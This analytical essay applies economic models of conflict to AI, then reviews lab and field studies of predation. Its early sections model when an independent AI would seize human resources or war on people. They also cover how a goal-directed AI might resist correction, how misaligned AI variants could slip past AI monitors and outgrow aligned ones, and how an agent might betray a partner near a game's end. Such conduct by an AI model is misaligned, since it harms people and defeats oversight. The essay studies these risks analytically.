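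Sekatskaya gives several reasons why an AI would keep to the contract after it gained rights. It might have come to share human values. Other AIs would also want protection and would help stop any AI that tried to seize power, acting faster than people could. AIs would also still depend on people to run power grids, chip factories and legal institutions, so a war would put their survival at risk.

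This dependence is her strongest reason, but also the one most likely to disappear. She grants that an advanced AI might eventually automate all physical work, and asks why it would start a war when it could have peace. In the models above, it would start one if it gained more from people's resources than it lost in the war. Help from other AIs is uncertain too. They have good reason to stop a rival from attacking them, but much less to stop one that attacks only people, especially if it offers them a share.

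A right against deletion lowers the risk of conflict by giving the AI less to fear from people, but raises it by removing one way people could deter the AI from attacking. Which effect is larger depends on how much the AI still needs people.

### How much an AI would leave to humans

Salib and Goldstein compare peace with war, while Mohseni asks whether a peaceful deal would leave people at least as well off as they were before AI. In his model, humans and an AI divide one stock of resources. The AI is fully productive if people cooperate and get enough to keep working and maintain their institutions. Otherwise it can produce only a fraction θ of what it could with their help, where θ measures the AI's independence from 0 (it can do nothing without people) to 1 (it doesn't need them).

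People may also be able to damage the AI if the two sides don't reach a deal. The imposable cost, c, is the fraction of the AI's maximum possible output that it would lose in such a conflict.

Suppose the AI could produce 100 with all the resources and full human cooperation. Alone it could produce 60, so θ is 0.6, and a conflict would cost it 5, so c is 0.05. Without a deal it gets 55. If people cooperate and receive 45 percent of the resources, the AI produces 55 with the rest, so it will accept any smaller share for them. In general, an AI that doesn't care about people will leave them at most

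1 − θ + c.

The share of resources people need depends on how productively they can use them. If AI makes resources ten times as productive when people use them, people need only a tenth as much to be as well off as before. They can stay that well off only if the share they need is smaller than 1 − θ + c.

| Independence (θ) | Imposable cost (c) | Most the AI would leave | Enough for people who need 10%? |
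|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.05 | 45% | Yes |
| 0.95 | 0.02 | 7% | No |
| 1 | 0.02 | 2% | No |
| 1 | 0.15 | 15% | Yes |

An AI that no longer needs people therefore leaves them a tenth of its output only if they can reduce that output by more than a tenth. In the last row, people are safe only because they can do damage, and the AI would be better off if they didn't exist. Mohseni calls a relationship mutualism only if each side gains from the other's existence, so he doesn't count this one.

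The condition also shows that comparative advantage proves little. If people can add anything to what the AI produces, θ is below 1. But they need 1 − θ to exceed the share they live on, unless they can make up the difference by threatening damage. Competition between AIs for human partners can raise people's share to 1 − θ but no further, because no AI will give them more than their help is worth.

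The AI's capability doesn't appear in the condition, because a more capable AI produces more both with people and without them. Capability still matters if it also makes the AI more independent or harder to hurt. For example, if people can destroy 10 units of output, c is 0.2 for an AI that produces 50 and 0.01 for one that produces 1,000. Mohseni assumes that both θ and the gap in strength grow with capability, but doesn't derive this from the model. If new jobs for people keep appearing, as some economists expect, θ might never reach 1.

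### Bargaining power and chokepoints

The AI might accept a deal that leaves people 45 percent, but it may be able to get one that leaves them much less. How the two sides split the gains depends on bargaining power, which includes patience, speed and the ability to make firm commitments. An AI with almost all the bargaining power gives people only enough to keep them working or what they would get without a deal, whichever is more.

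Suppose people need 10 percent of resources to be as well off as before AI, but will keep working for 5 percent, and would be half as well off as before without a deal. An AI with strong bargaining power offers them 5 percent. This leaves them about 62 percent as well off as before, according to the formula for human welfare that Mohseni uses in his calculations. This can happen even if the AI can produce nothing without them.

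To see how often bargaining power matters, Mohseni solved the model for 16,384 combinations of parameter values. A deal that left both sides better off was possible in 62 percent of them, but an AI with no concern for people agreed to one in only 37 percent. These percentages depend on the ranges he chose, so they aren't probabilities. In another example, people needed a third of all resources, and the AI became more independent and better at bargaining over time. People became worse off than they had been when the AI could do about a third of its work without them. Until it could do two thirds, the AI could still have gained from a deal that left people better off than they had been.

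People have little bargaining power when the AI can replace one group of them with another. If ten countries can supply the same chips, the AI buys from whichever asks least, and they undercut each other until the seller is no better off than if it hadn't sold. This can happen even if the AI depends completely on chips. To keep any bargaining power, the suppliers have to act together, or one of them has to control something the AI needs and can't get elsewhere.

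A chokepoint mainly protects the people who control it. In Mohseni's example, 5 percent of people control the computing supply. They stay above their former welfare until the AI is 92 percent independent, even if it cares nothing for them. When the AI is only half independent, everyone else already needs it to care a great deal about people to avoid ending up worse off. Much of this gap comes from Mohseni's assumptions that the majority bargains less well and has more to lose. With the same bargaining power and losses as the small group, the majority would also be safe when the AI is half independent.

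### How much the AI would have to care

Once people have no leverage, they depend on the AI's concern for them. Let the AI put a weight of α on human welfare and 1 − α on its own output, and let κ be what it could produce with all the resources. An independent AI with all the bargaining power gives people more until the next unit is worth as much to it in its own hands. They get enough to be as well off as before only if

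α ≥ κ/(κ + u′),

where u′ is the rate at which human welfare rises with extra resources when people have just enough. If people need a tenth of resources, u′ is about 3.7 in Mohseni's formula. The required α is then 0.73 if κ is 10, 0.96 if κ is 100 and 0.996 if κ is 1,000. The exact values depend on how one measures welfare and output, but the required weight approaches 1 as the AI becomes more capable.

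This assumes the AI's goal is insatiable. If it already has all the resources it can use, leaving the rest to people doesn't reduce its output, so the slightest concern for them is enough. The required weight also stops rising if people's productivity grows as fast as the AI's. In the example, the weight stays at 0.73 if resources in human hands become 100 times as productive when κ is 100, and 1,000 times as productive when κ is 1,000.

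People would then need only a hundredth or a thousandth of all resources, so they would also need very little leverage to protect themselves. I think the best hope in the model for people facing a very capable AI is that the share of resources they need may shrink faster than their usefulness does. Mohseni doubts that this share can keep shrinking indefinitely, because people need some land, food and energy however good the technology gets.

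Developers could try to build AIs that want only a limited amount. The costless-seizure model's author is optimistic about this approach, but expects these AIs to have less influence than AIs with unlimited wants and to be deployed less often.

Even a satiable AI may resist correction, because people might stop it before it reaches its goal. Mohseni considers people who value both goods and control over the AI. Suppose control makes up a fifth of what they care about, and with full control they would correct the AI half the time. An AI that expects to achieve its goal completely if left alone needs an α of at least 0.71 to accept that control. If they would correct it only a tenth of the time, 0.33 is enough. Better oversight therefore requires an AI that cares more about people, unless people can impose it by force.

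### Deals over time and competing AIs

People may halt the development of an AI even if it cares about them, because they fear a worse deal later. In one example, Mohseni varied how independent and how good at bargaining the later AI would be. When the AI cared nothing for people, they stopped it in 65 percent of cases even though some later deal would have been better for both sides. With an α of 0.8, the figure rose to 86 percent, because the AI's concern had made the present deal so good that people had more to lose. It fell to 43 percent at 0.99 and to zero at 0.998. A modest improvement in an AI's values can therefore make a wasteful halt more likely.

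Competition can also remove AIs that care about people. Suppose aligned variants leave a tenth of their resources to people, misaligned variants leave nothing, and each variant grows in proportion to what it keeps. An aligned variant with 100 units keeps 90. A misaligned one that loses half its resources when detected keeps 100 − 50q on average, where q is the probability of detection. That probability must therefore be at least 20 percent to stop misaligned variants from outgrowing aligned ones.

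Using AIs to monitor other AIs makes this less secure, because misaligned monitors may not report anyone. Suppose monitors would catch 40 percent of misaligned variants if all the monitors were aligned, and the rate falls in proportion to the share of monitors that are misaligned. When half the population is misaligned, detection is down to 20 percent, the threshold below which misaligned variants spread. They therefore die out if they start at less than half the population and take over if they start at more. If fully aligned monitors would catch only 25 percent, the tipping point drops to a fifth of the population.

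One generous AI can't protect people for long if it shares the world with selfish ones that grow faster. Everything it gives away slows its growth, so its share of all resources shrinks, and so does the amount it can give. Mohseni proves that if AIs grow in proportion to what they keep, even one AI that cares too little about people eventually reduces their share to the minimum they need or less.

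It is uncertain whether AIs will spread this way. Developers now decide which models to copy and retire, and customers decide which to use, so a model that keeps more for itself may spread less. Mohseni counts these choices as penalties, since a model that loses customers loses resources. The 20 percent condition then applies to developers and customers as well as official monitors, and they can reject misaligned variants only if they notice them.

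### Whether an independent AI would leave people alone

Barnett argues that once an AI no longer needs people, it has less reason to harm them. Few people today have any reason to attack hunter-gatherers, who are easy to defeat but control little that others want. If hunter-gatherers ran the world's governments, their rivals would have a much stronger motive to remove them. People who had lost their influence over an AI economy might be safe because they, too, would control little that others wanted.

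Mohseni agrees that people would keep what they had if the AI could get everything it wanted without touching it. But people destroy the habitat of wild animals that pose no threat to them because they want the land. Barnett replies that people, unlike animals, can negotiate, trade and make agreements. This helps people only if they have something to offer or the AI cares about keeping its agreements.

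An AI could also impoverish people legally, by outbidding them. Suppose a household has an income of 100 and needs 80 units of energy, which sell for 1 each. If AI companies bid the price up to 2, the household can afford only 50 units. A household that owns a power station gains from the same price rise. The economist Robin Hanson suggests that people could live on income from what they own, like pensioners, under laws that humans and AIs both accept.

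This would protect people with enough property as long as someone enforced their ownership. Mohseni points out that once people have lost their leverage, the enforcer must be either another AI, which would have to care about them, or a constraint built into the AI itself, which is a form of alignment. People who own nothing would also need a share of an AI's or another person's income.

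## Checking the predictions in laboratory experiments

All these models assume that agents work out what they would gain by taking and act on the answer. This is hard to test in real conflicts because no two wars or thefts differ in only one respect, so economists run small versions of the models in the laboratory with paid volunteers. Abbink's *Laboratory Experiments on Conflict* reviews about fifteen of these experiments, the first from the late 1990s.

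In a typical design, two students start with 100 tokens each and privately decide how many to spend on fighting. The rest become income. A computer splits their combined income according to the ratio form, and the experimenter exchanges the tokens for cash, so a careless choice costs the student money. With m = 1, the guns-and-butter model predicts an equilibrium in which each student spends 50 tokens on fighting and ends up with 50, although each would have 100 if neither fought. Researchers see whether people come closer to the equilibrium or to peace, then change one condition, such as m, and check whether behaviour changes as the model predicts.

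### Fighting over joint output

Durham, Hirshleifer and Smith (1998), in *Do the Rich Get Richer and the Poor Poorer?*, ran the first of these tests, with 279 people in 24 sessions. Their twelve treatments varied how unequal the two players' endowments were, whether m was 1 or 4, and whether players kept the same partner or met a new one each round. With equal endowments, the model predicts that each player spends half of their endowment on fighting when m is 1 and 80 percent when m is 4.

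People did fight harder when m was 4. They generally spent less on fighting than the model predicts, but their choices were much closer to its prediction than to peace. Players with fixed partners departed further from the prediction, and by the sixteenth round choices were further from it than they had been on average. When one player fought less than predicted, the partner tended to do so too. Durham and colleagues think this pattern is consistent with people learning to cooperate, though most remained far from cooperating.

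The experiment also tested the paradox of power, in which poorer contenders gain on richer ones because they fight harder. Poorer players gained on richer ones only in the treatments where the model predicts it. The main discrepancy was that very poor players usually kept something back, although the model predicts that they would spend everything on fighting. Abbink points out that these players couldn't have spent more than they had, so any mistake would have lowered their spending.

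A more recent experiment shows that the result can reverse when winning makes the next win easier. In *Ruling the Roost* (2024), groups of six competed repeatedly for positions of power. When holders could use their power for patronage, the top player won almost half the positions and the bottom player won 2 percent. Without patronage, the shares were 20 and 13 percent, and winning once made a player less likely to win again. The guns-and-butter model leaves out any feedback from one win to the next, so the paradox of power is a poor guide where winners can use what they take to win again.

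### Attack against defence

In Grossman and Kim's model, the owner builds a defence and the attacker then responds. The model predicts that as attack effectiveness (a) rises, the attacker will go from making no attack to devoting everything to attack, and then back to a mixture of attack and work. This pattern is odd, which makes it useful for testing. The simplified case from the discussion of defence has a milder version, because a more effective attacker facing a weaker defence needs less effort.

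Anderton and Carter (1997), in *An Experimental Test of a Predator-Prey Model of Conflict*, tested one value of *a* from each of the three ranges. People played eight rounds, each against a new opponent. More than half of all outcomes matched the prediction exactly, as did more than two thirds in the final rounds. Attackers chose the most profitable reply to the defence they faced 86 percent of the time. Defenders, who had to guess how the attacker would respond, made their most profitable choice 65 percent of the time.

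This is the strongest laboratory support for the models, but the design made the attacker's problem easy. Attackers could see the defence and only had to compare a few options, which is easier than what a thief faces when guessing whether there is a hidden alarm.

### Anarchy with and without a state

Duffy and Kim (2003), in *Anarchy in the Laboratory (and the Role of the State)*, studied larger groups, where everyone has to guess what many other people will do. Their experiment involved 63 students. In three sessions, groups of ten played 30 rounds without a state. In every round, each player chose to be a producer or a predator, and producers also chose how much of their time to spend on defence. In three other sessions, an eleventh student acted as the state and set the level of defence for all producers before the others chose their roles. This student earned the same as a producer.

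The experimenters set *a* to 3.4, so attack was far more effective than defence. The table compares the model's predictions with average behaviour in the last ten rounds.

| | Predators predicted | Predators observed | Defence predicted | Defence observed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No state | 7 of 10 | Slightly more than 7 | 70% of time | 56% |
| State | 0 of 10 | 0.6 | 80% of time | 79% |

Without a state, producers defended too little, which attracted more predators. In one session, defence averaged only 29 percent over the last ten rounds. Twice in that session all ten players chose to be predators, so there was nothing to take. Most players also switched between the two roles instead of settling into one.

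The students acting as the state took about ten rounds to find the 80 percent defence level, and then kept trying to lower it. If everyone had continued to produce with defence at 70 percent, each player would have earned $1.80 a round instead of $1.20. But the first player to become a predator would have earned about $2.26. Each time the state cut defence to 70 percent, between four and eight players became predators.

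Players earned an average of $34.95 with a state and $28.60 without one, a gap of about $6. The model predicts a gap of about $20. Groups without a state did better than predicted because they spent less time on defence and so produced more, while groups with a state lost income during the early rounds of trial and error.

The result supports the claim that a defence set in advance and visible to everyone can stop predation. It is weaker evidence about real governments, because the experimental one gained nothing by seizing property, unlike the kings in Boyce and Bruner's account. Duffy and Kim leave open whether the state helped by forcing producers to defend themselves or just by telling them what level of defence to aim for, and they suggest testing a state that can only recommend a level. With three sessions of each kind, one unusual group can change the averages a good deal.

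Stronger property rights also helped in a simpler setting. Bruner and Oxoby (2008), in *Can Foreign Aid Buy Investment?*, had pairs play a conflict game once and varied how secure property was. Greater security reduced conflict and increased investment.

### Property without enforcement

The experiments above fix when people move and what they may choose. In 2008, Powell and Wilson removed much of that structure and called the result a Hobbesian jungle, after the philosopher Thomas Hobbes, who described life without government as a war of all against all. As Abbink describes it, six people in each session earned an endowment in a quiz. They could then keep it or spend it on attack or defence, and could attack anyone at any time. A successful attacker took everything the victim had left.

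People earned only from the tokens they kept, so a group that never armed would have earned the maximum. Groups actually earned between 14 and 71 percent of it. In some groups people learned to leave each other alone, while in others they fought more as time went on. All the groups faced the same incentives, so it is hard to predict from incentives alone what a particular group will do.

*Anarchy, Groups, and Conflict*, a follow-up experiment by Smith, Skarbek and Wilson, let people form groups and pool their weapons. The philosopher Robert Nozick had argued that people without a government would form protective associations, which would eventually merge into something like a state. In the experiment, allowing groups did not increase cooperation and may have increased conflict.

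Kimbrough, Smith and Wilson (2010), in *Exchange, Theft, and the Social Formation of Property*, added trade. People could specialise and exchange goods, but they could also take each other's goods without effort or loss. Under the marginal rule, a selfish player with no concern for later rounds should therefore have taken everything within reach. Yet some groups developed respect for property when members organised themselves, understood what they could gain from trade, persuaded the others that everyone would benefit if nobody stole, and then behaved accordingly.

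Giving people ways to protect their own goods made outcomes worse on average. In the barbed wire study, by contrast, cheap fences raised production. One difference is that farmers can't make agreements with a neighbour's cattle, whereas these players could secure their goods by agreement, and buying protection may have made them try less hard to reach one.

Early experience of theft can have lasting effects. In *Historical Property Rights, Sociality, and the Emergence of Impersonal Exchange*, the same three researchers placed people in three villages that needed to cooperate to import a good. Groups with a history of unenforced property rights found it harder to specialise and trade over long distances. The models in earlier sections mostly predict behaviour from present and future payoffs, so they would not predict this effect.

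### Spending too much in contests

People competing for a fixed prize usually spend more than the models predict. In *The Effects of Conflict Budget on the Intensity of Conflict*, Baik, Chowdhury and Ramalingam (2019) had 267 participants compete 25 times in groups of three for a prize of 180 tokens. Participants had budgets of 90, 180 or 540 tokens a round. With m = 1, the model predicts that each will spend 40 tokens, whatever the budget.

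| Budget per player | Predicted spending | Average spending | Spent by all three on a prize of 180 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90 | 40 | 46 | 139 |
| 180 | 40 | 70 | 209 |
| 540 | 40 | 46 | 138 |

With the middle budget, the three players together spent more than the prize was worth. On average, each would have been better off spending nothing.

Mistakes could explain the rise from 46 to 70, because a larger budget leaves more room to overspend, but they can't explain the fall back to 46 when the budget was largest. Baik and colleagues attribute the fall to wealth, since winning another 180 tokens matters less to someone who already has 540. To check this, they kept the middle budget and gave players an extra fixed payment that they couldn't use in the contest. Spending fell to about the level seen with the largest budget.

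Individual choices also vary widely around the averages. In a contest reported in *Behavioral Variation in Tullock Contests* (Masiliunas, Mengel and Reiss, 2014), only 7 percent of choices matched the equilibrium, compared with the 6.25 percent expected from random choice. Differences in how people feel about risk or about other players could not explain the variation, so the researchers considered the difficulty of the task, which requires players to guess what their rivals will do and then calculate the best reply. The attacker in Anderton and Carter's experiment did not have to guess, which may be why the results fitted the theory so much better.

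Other explanations propose that players gain something from winning that the experimenter's payoff table leaves out. Abbink suggests that winning a fight brings more than the prize, and cites work by Herrmann and Orzen that explains the extra spending by spite, a wish to see the rival do worse. Some players may also enjoy controlling what other people get, an attraction that economists have largely ignored, according to *Allure of Power* (2025).

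People can also overspend when they fight over what they produce. In *On the escalation and de-escalation of conflict* (Lacomba, Lagos and colleagues, 2013), 76 people played a version of the guns-and-butter game with m = 1. The winner of each fight could choose how much of the loser's income to take. When people met a new opponent each round, they spent 52 percent of their endowment on fighting at first, close to the predicted half, and 72 percent by the tenth round.

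No guess about the opponent can justify spending that much, because a player who wants only to maximise average earnings never gains by spending more than half their tokens. Spending rose because players who had been outspent raised theirs sharply in the next round, while those who had outspent their opponents did not cut theirs. With 100 tokens each, players would have earned an average of 50 at the predicted level of fighting, but they earned about 28 at the tenth-round level.

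These results seem to conflict with those of Durham and colleagues, who found less fighting than predicted. The way players divided the output may explain part of the difference. Durham and colleagues gave each player a share, whereas here a lottery gave one player the chance to take everything. In two extra treatments by Lacomba and colleagues, average spending was 69 percent when the winner automatically took everything and 58 percent when players shared the output in proportion to their spending. Even 58 percent is above the prediction, so something else must also have differed.

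### Peace between repeated partners

The same 76 people also played ten rounds with a fixed partner, and average spending on fighting fell to 38 percent. Thirteen of the 38 pairs made a lasting peace and spent about 6 percent on fighting over the ten rounds. The other 25 never had a peaceful round and spent 55 percent. The peaceful pairs therefore earned about twice as much.

Five pairs were peaceful from the start. In the other eight, one partner first spent nothing on fighting while the other was still armed, and so was certain to lose that round. Peace followed 24 percent of the time after a player did this early in the game, and never when both had spent something. If the winner took relatively little from the disarmed partner, peace followed 44 percent of the time, compared with 6 percent if the winner took more.

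Taken at face value, these figures make disarming early look like a good gamble. When each player had 100 tokens, one who disarmed gave up about 45 tokens for a one-in-four chance of earning about 55 more in every later round. That gains tokens on average if success would bring at least four peaceful rounds. All the lasting peaces began in the first five rounds. But players who disarmed may have done so because they sensed that their partner was willing to stop, so the gamble could have been worse for the players who didn't disarm.

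In experiments where people can steal from one another, most also steal far less when they can exchange messages. Abbink, Dong and Huang (2022), in *Preventive Wars*, found a similar effect in a game with the commitment problem from the earlier discussion of war. A rising power makes an offer in each of two stages, and a declining power accepts or fights, knowing that it will be weaker in the second stage. Communication and repeated play both made war less likely. As Fearon's theory predicts, war was also less likely when the shift in power was smaller or when the rising power could commit to its later offer. When fighting was very costly, wars almost disappeared under some of the bargaining rules.

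In the earlier example of a war that would destroy 20 of 100 disputed units, two evenly matched sides would both rather toss a coin for all 100 units than fight. But a side with an 80 percent chance of winning expects 64 units from the war and only 50 from the toss, so it refuses. *Parity Promotes Peace* tested the prediction that near-equals can settle by a random device while much stronger players have no reason to agree, and found that people largely behaved as predicted. A lottery weighted 80 to 20 could satisfy the stronger side, but only if both sides agreed on the odds.

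Unequal power also lowered a group's total earnings in an experiment by Cox, Sadiraj and Walker (2024), where some players had better information and could take from what others had contributed to a common fund or left in it. The loss was larger when the task was to refrain from taking rather than to contribute. *Competition or Collusion* studied elites who could fight each other and demand tribute from peasants. Greater access to peasants sharply increased violence among the elites, while limited access led them to extract more tribute. This suggests that in Thompson's game with rival AIs, competition may protect people from heavy taxes but expose them to fighting between their rulers.

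### Whether people dislike stealing

Laboratory experiments are less informative about conscience than they may seem, because researchers usually avoid moral language. Duffy and Kim, for example, called predators "Type A" players and defence "Action 1". Someone who would never rob a neighbour may happily choose Type A. Neutral wording lets researchers measure the effect of payoffs alone, but it probably makes people look more willing to steal than they would be outside the laboratory.

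Even so, fighting first seems to remove much of people's moral restraint. Lacomba and colleagues found that winners who met a new opponent each round took 98 percent of the loser's income. An earlier study found that people took 77 percent in the dictator game, where one person decides how to divide money with another.

Lacomba and colleagues suggest that winners may be retaliating, or may feel that they have earned the money. The second explanation has some support from dictator games in which people who had earned the money took about 95 percent of it. But this effect may not be general. *The Entitlement Effect in the Ultimatum Game* reports three experiments, with more than 1,250 people, that tested for a similar effect in a game where one player proposes a division and the other can reject it. The results did not reproduce the original finding that people who earn the right to propose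 offer less.

### Whether an AI agent would behave the same way

An AI agent that can calculate the best reply exactly would avoid one cause of overspending, so it might fit the models better than people do and waste less in a single contest. Between repeated partners, however, exact reasoning could do harm. If both players know a game will last ten rounds, a selfish player has no reason to keep the peace in the last one. Both can foresee this, so they have no reason to keep the peace in the ninth round either, and the same reasoning leads them to fight from the first. The thirteen peaceful pairs earned more because they didn't follow this reasoning, at least until some of them fought in the last round. An AI agent that expected its partner to behave like them would do best to keep the peace for most of the game and attack shortly before the end.

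Restraint also requires partners to recognise each other. An agent that can easily start again under a new name is more like the strangers, whose spending on fighting rose from round to round.

An AI agent whose goal is to beat a rival can overspend even without human emotions. Suppose two agents compete for a block of computing time worth 100 units, with m = 1, and an evaluator scores each by how far it finishes ahead of the other. Winning rather than losing raises an agent's score by 200, because it gains 100 and keeps its rival from gaining 100. Each agent therefore spends 50 units instead of 25, and together they use up the block's whole value. A developer who ranks agents against each other could create this incentive by accident. An agent rewarded only for its own computing time would not have this reason to overspend. A model trained on human writing may still have picked up human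 habits, but only tests on the models themselves can show whether it has.

People's willingness to destroy their own goods after losing a fight departs from the models and could protect them against AI. Lacomba and colleagues ran versions of their game in which losers could destroy their goods before the winner took them. A selfish loser gains nothing by doing this, so the threat shouldn't discourage anyone from fighting. Yet in games between strangers, such destruction could lower spending on fighting and leave the players with more overall. If people would also destroy property that an AI was about to seize, the AI would have to expect to gain less from taking it. An AI that cares only about its remaining resources would find it harder to make the same threat credible.

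## Checking the predictions in field data

In laboratory experiments, students risk a few dollars, and the experimenter decides what peaceful work pays. In the field, researchers have to wait for something to change what people earn or could steal, then see whether fighting, raiding or theft changes too.

The marginal rule predicts that predation will fall when honest work pays better (the opportunity-cost effect) and rise when there is more worth taking (the rapacity effect). A single price change can have both effects. If the price of coffee rises, pickers earn more, but a stolen sack is also worth more.

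Suppose a labourer earns 10 a day picking coffee and could get 9 from a gang that robs farms. If the coffee price doubles, his wage might rise to 18 but the gang's pay to only 14, because coffee is only part of what it steals. The advantage of honest work grows from 1 to 4. Now suppose he lives near an oil field, where few local people work in oil. If the oil price doubles, his wage stays at 10, but a gang that steals oil from a pipeline can now offer him 16, so he joins it.

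The economists Ernesto Dal Bó and Pedro Dal Bó turned this reasoning into a model. It predicts that higher prices reduce conflict when a good takes a lot of labour to produce, and increase it when a good mostly takes machinery. Researchers can therefore separate the two effects by comparing goods. They usually choose goods with a world price, which local fighting can't change, and compare places that produce a lot of the good with places that produce little.

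### Coffee and oil in Colombia

In *Commodity Price Shocks and Civil Conflict*, Dube and Vargas (2013) made this comparison for Colombia's civil war, in which left-wing guerrillas fought the government and right-wing paramilitaries. Their data cover more than 21,000 violent episodes from 1988 to 2005 in over 900 municipalities.

The price of coffee fell by 68 percent between 1997 and 2003. In a 2009 draft of their article, Dube and Vargas estimated that the drop led to 4 percent more guerrilla attacks, 7 percent more paramilitary attacks and 8 percent more clashes in the average coffee municipality, relative to places that grew none. Wages in the coffee areas also fell, as the opportunity-cost explanation requires.

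As the price of oil rose by 137 percent between 1998 and 2005, paramilitary attacks rose by an extra 13 percent in the average oil-producing municipality and an extra 27 percent where pipelines carried the oil. Thieves had drilled so many holes in the main pipeline that people called it the flute. Armed groups also took public money, because municipalities received a share of the value of the oil they produced. The mayors of six oil towns gave one paramilitary group control of more than half their budgets.

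Coffee and oil differ in many ways besides the labour they need, so Dube and Vargas repeated the analysis for other exports. Sugar, bananas, palm oil and tobacco followed the pattern of coffee, while coal and gold followed that of oil. They also checked whether ruined coffee farmers had planted coca, the raw material of cocaine, which would have given armed groups something new to fight over. Satellite images showed no extra coca planting in the coffee areas.

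### Food prices in Africa

Food is harder to analyse because a price rise helps farmers and hurts everyone who buys food. In *The Economic Origins of Conflict in Africa*, McGuirk and Burke (2020) separated these groups. They also distinguished what they call factor conflict, in which organised groups fight for lasting control of land, from output conflict, in which people take food, money or other goods and leave.

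The model predicts that groups are more likely to fight over land when crop prices are low, but only if the low prices are temporary. Suppose a group's harvest normally sells for 100. Attacking a neighbour would take labour away from farming and reduce this year's harvest by 40 percent, while the chance of winning the neighbour's land is worth 35. In a normal year, the group would give up 40 by attacking, so it farms. If prices halve for one year, it would give up only 20, but the land is still worth about 35 because prices will recover, so it attacks. If prices halve permanently, the chance of winning the land is worth only 17.5, so the group keeps farming.

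Theft of food should follow the opposite pattern. Suppose a farm worker earns 10 a day and a sack of maize sells for 5, so a day's wage buys two sacks. He could steal one and a half sacks in a day by robbing farms. If the price doubles before wages catch up, a day's wage buys only one sack, and robbery brings him more food than work. A stolen sack feeds his family for no longer than before, but his wage buys less. So for people who buy their food, a price rise encourages theft mainly by lowering its opportunity cost.

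With cash crops such as coffee and cocoa, researchers can study the value of loot separately from the buying power of wages. Cocoa isn't a staple food for people who live near a cocoa farm, so a higher cocoa price makes the harvest more valuable to a thief without reducing what a wage buys.

To test these predictions, McGuirk and Burke divided Africa into 10,229 squares about 55 kilometres wide. They combined maps of what farmers grew in each square with world prices. African wars hardly affect those prices because the continent grows only about 6 percent of the world's cereals. They then compared squares within the same country and year.

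Organised groups fought a battle in 2.7 percent of squares in an average year. When the prices of locally grown crops rose by one standard deviation, a typical year-to-year movement, that share fell by about 0.4 percentage points, or 15 percent. Riots and violence against civilians, the study's main measure of output conflict, became 15 percent more likely. The increase was 17 percent for food crops alone, and there was none for cash crops.

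The cash-crop result fits poorly with the rapacity effect. The model predicted that higher cash-crop prices would also increase theft, though by less than higher food prices. A hungry thief may find it hard to sell stolen cocoa, whereas a Colombian paramilitary group could sell oil on the black market or take over a town's budget.

The measure of output conflict is also broad. For every 100 cases in which a square had such an event in a given year, the event notes mention rioting 39 times, and raids, looting or theft about 40 times. Some of the events may be protests in which nobody took anything. McGuirk and Burke therefore turned to the Afrobarometer, a survey that asks people in many African countries whether anyone has stolen from their home or attacked them. Compared with a similar rise in cash-crop prices, a rise in food prices made commercial farmers in food-growing areas about 14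 percent more likely to report a theft. Physical attacks rose by about 13 percent, though that estimate is less certain.

The evidence on battles is weaker for people who buy food. Higher prices for the foods people eat made battles about 9 percent more likely, though this increase could be due to chance. The effect on battles already under way was clearer, with higher prices making fighting about 17 percent less likely to stop by the next year.

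The total effect of a price rise on fighting depends on how many people grow food and how many buy it, so studying only farmers can lead to the wrong prediction. McGuirk and Burke estimate that the rise in crop prices between 2004 and 2008 raised the risk of battles by 18.8 percent through buyers and lowered it by 12.9 percent through producers. Crops grow in 63 percent of grid squares, so the average effect was 18.8 − 0.63 × 12.9, an increase of about 11 percent.

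*Food fights*, the International Growth Centre's summary of the study, proposes public work programmes that move from cities to the countryside when food prices fall, and back when they rise. Such a programme would raise w wherever it was lowest.

### Changing honest earnings alone

The African results depend on a model to separate the effect of wages from the effect of loot. In *Income Opportunities and Sea Piracy in Indonesia* (2016), the economist Sebastian Axbard studied a case where natural changes in fishing conditions affect what people can earn from fishing but have little effect on the cargo of passing ships. He used satellite data to measure fishing conditions in each area every month, and found that piracy fell when they improved.

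The weather could also affect piracy directly, for example if rough seas made it hard to board a ship. Axbard ran several checks for this and concluded that the weather affected piracy through fishing income.

An experiment can rule out such influences by changing earnings at random. Blattman and Annan (2016) did this in *Can Employment Reduce Lawlessness and Rebellion?*, with men in Liberia who were mining illegally or occupying rubber plantations some years after the country's civil war. According to *The Impact of Employment on High-Risk Men in Liberia*, a summary by the research network J-PAL, the study covered 1,123 men, more than 70 percent of them former fighters. Of these, 640 were chosen at random and offered several months of training in farming, along with counselling and about $125 worth of tools and supplies.

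Fourteen months after the programme, these men spent about three more hours a week farming than the others, who averaged 12. They spent 18 percent less time on illegal mining, logging and similar work, from an average of almost 16 hours a week. But they were as likely as before to do some illegal work. The marginal rule predicts this for people who already mix making with taking, since a modest rise in w moves some of their hours from taking to making but doesn't lead them to stop taking.

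During the study, war broke out in neighbouring Côte d'Ivoire, and recruiters looked for Liberian mercenaries. Men who had received the offer took part in about 20 percent fewer recruitment activities, such as meeting recruiters, and were 40 percent less likely to say they would fight for $1,000. Few men in either group showed much interest. All these figures are self-reported, and some men may have hidden illegal work from interviewers they connected with the programme.

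About a third of the trained men did not get all their supplies because of delivery problems, and the programme promised them cash later instead. They cut their illegal hours by 32 percent, compared with 15 percent for the men who got their supplies on time, and they took less part in recruitment. They farmed less than the men with supplies, so higher farming earnings can't explain the difference. J-PAL suggests that they stayed in their villages to avoid missing the payment. The promised cash worked like the bonds proposed for AI agents, because a man who left to mine or fight could lose it. This comparison is weaker evidence than the main result, because delivery problems rather than a random draw determined who had to wait.

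The programme cost about $1,275 per man and, according to McGuirk and Burke, raised incomes by around $12 a month. At that rate, the extra income would take almost nine years to match the cost.

### Why the studies disagree

Dozens of other studies have linked commodity prices to war, with conflicting results. Blair, Christensen and Rudkin (2021), in *Do Commodity Price Shocks Cause Armed Conflict?*, searched more than 3,300 records and found 46 studies that used price changes that originated outside the conflict area. They could put the results of 37 of these on a common scale.

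Across all commodities combined, prices had no effect on conflict. The results for separate commodities show why. In the table, −0.021 means that when prices rise by one standard deviation, conflict falls by 2.1 percent of a standard deviation.

| Commodity | Average effect in these studies | Average effect if true effects vary between settings |
|---|---|---|
| Farm goods | −0.021 | −0.009 (could be chance) |
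| Oil and gas | +0.010 | +0.010 |
| Minerals that people dig by hand, such as river diamonds | +0.004 | +0.004 (weak evidence) |
| Minerals from commercial mines | 0.000 | +0.003 (could be chance) |

The signs for farm goods and oil match the Colombian results. Digging minerals by hand employs many people, which should reduce conflict, but the minerals are also easy to steal and carry. Conflict rises with their price, so the rapacity effect seems slightly stronger. Blair and colleagues found no effect for commercial mines, but they had only four estimates, too few to conclude much.

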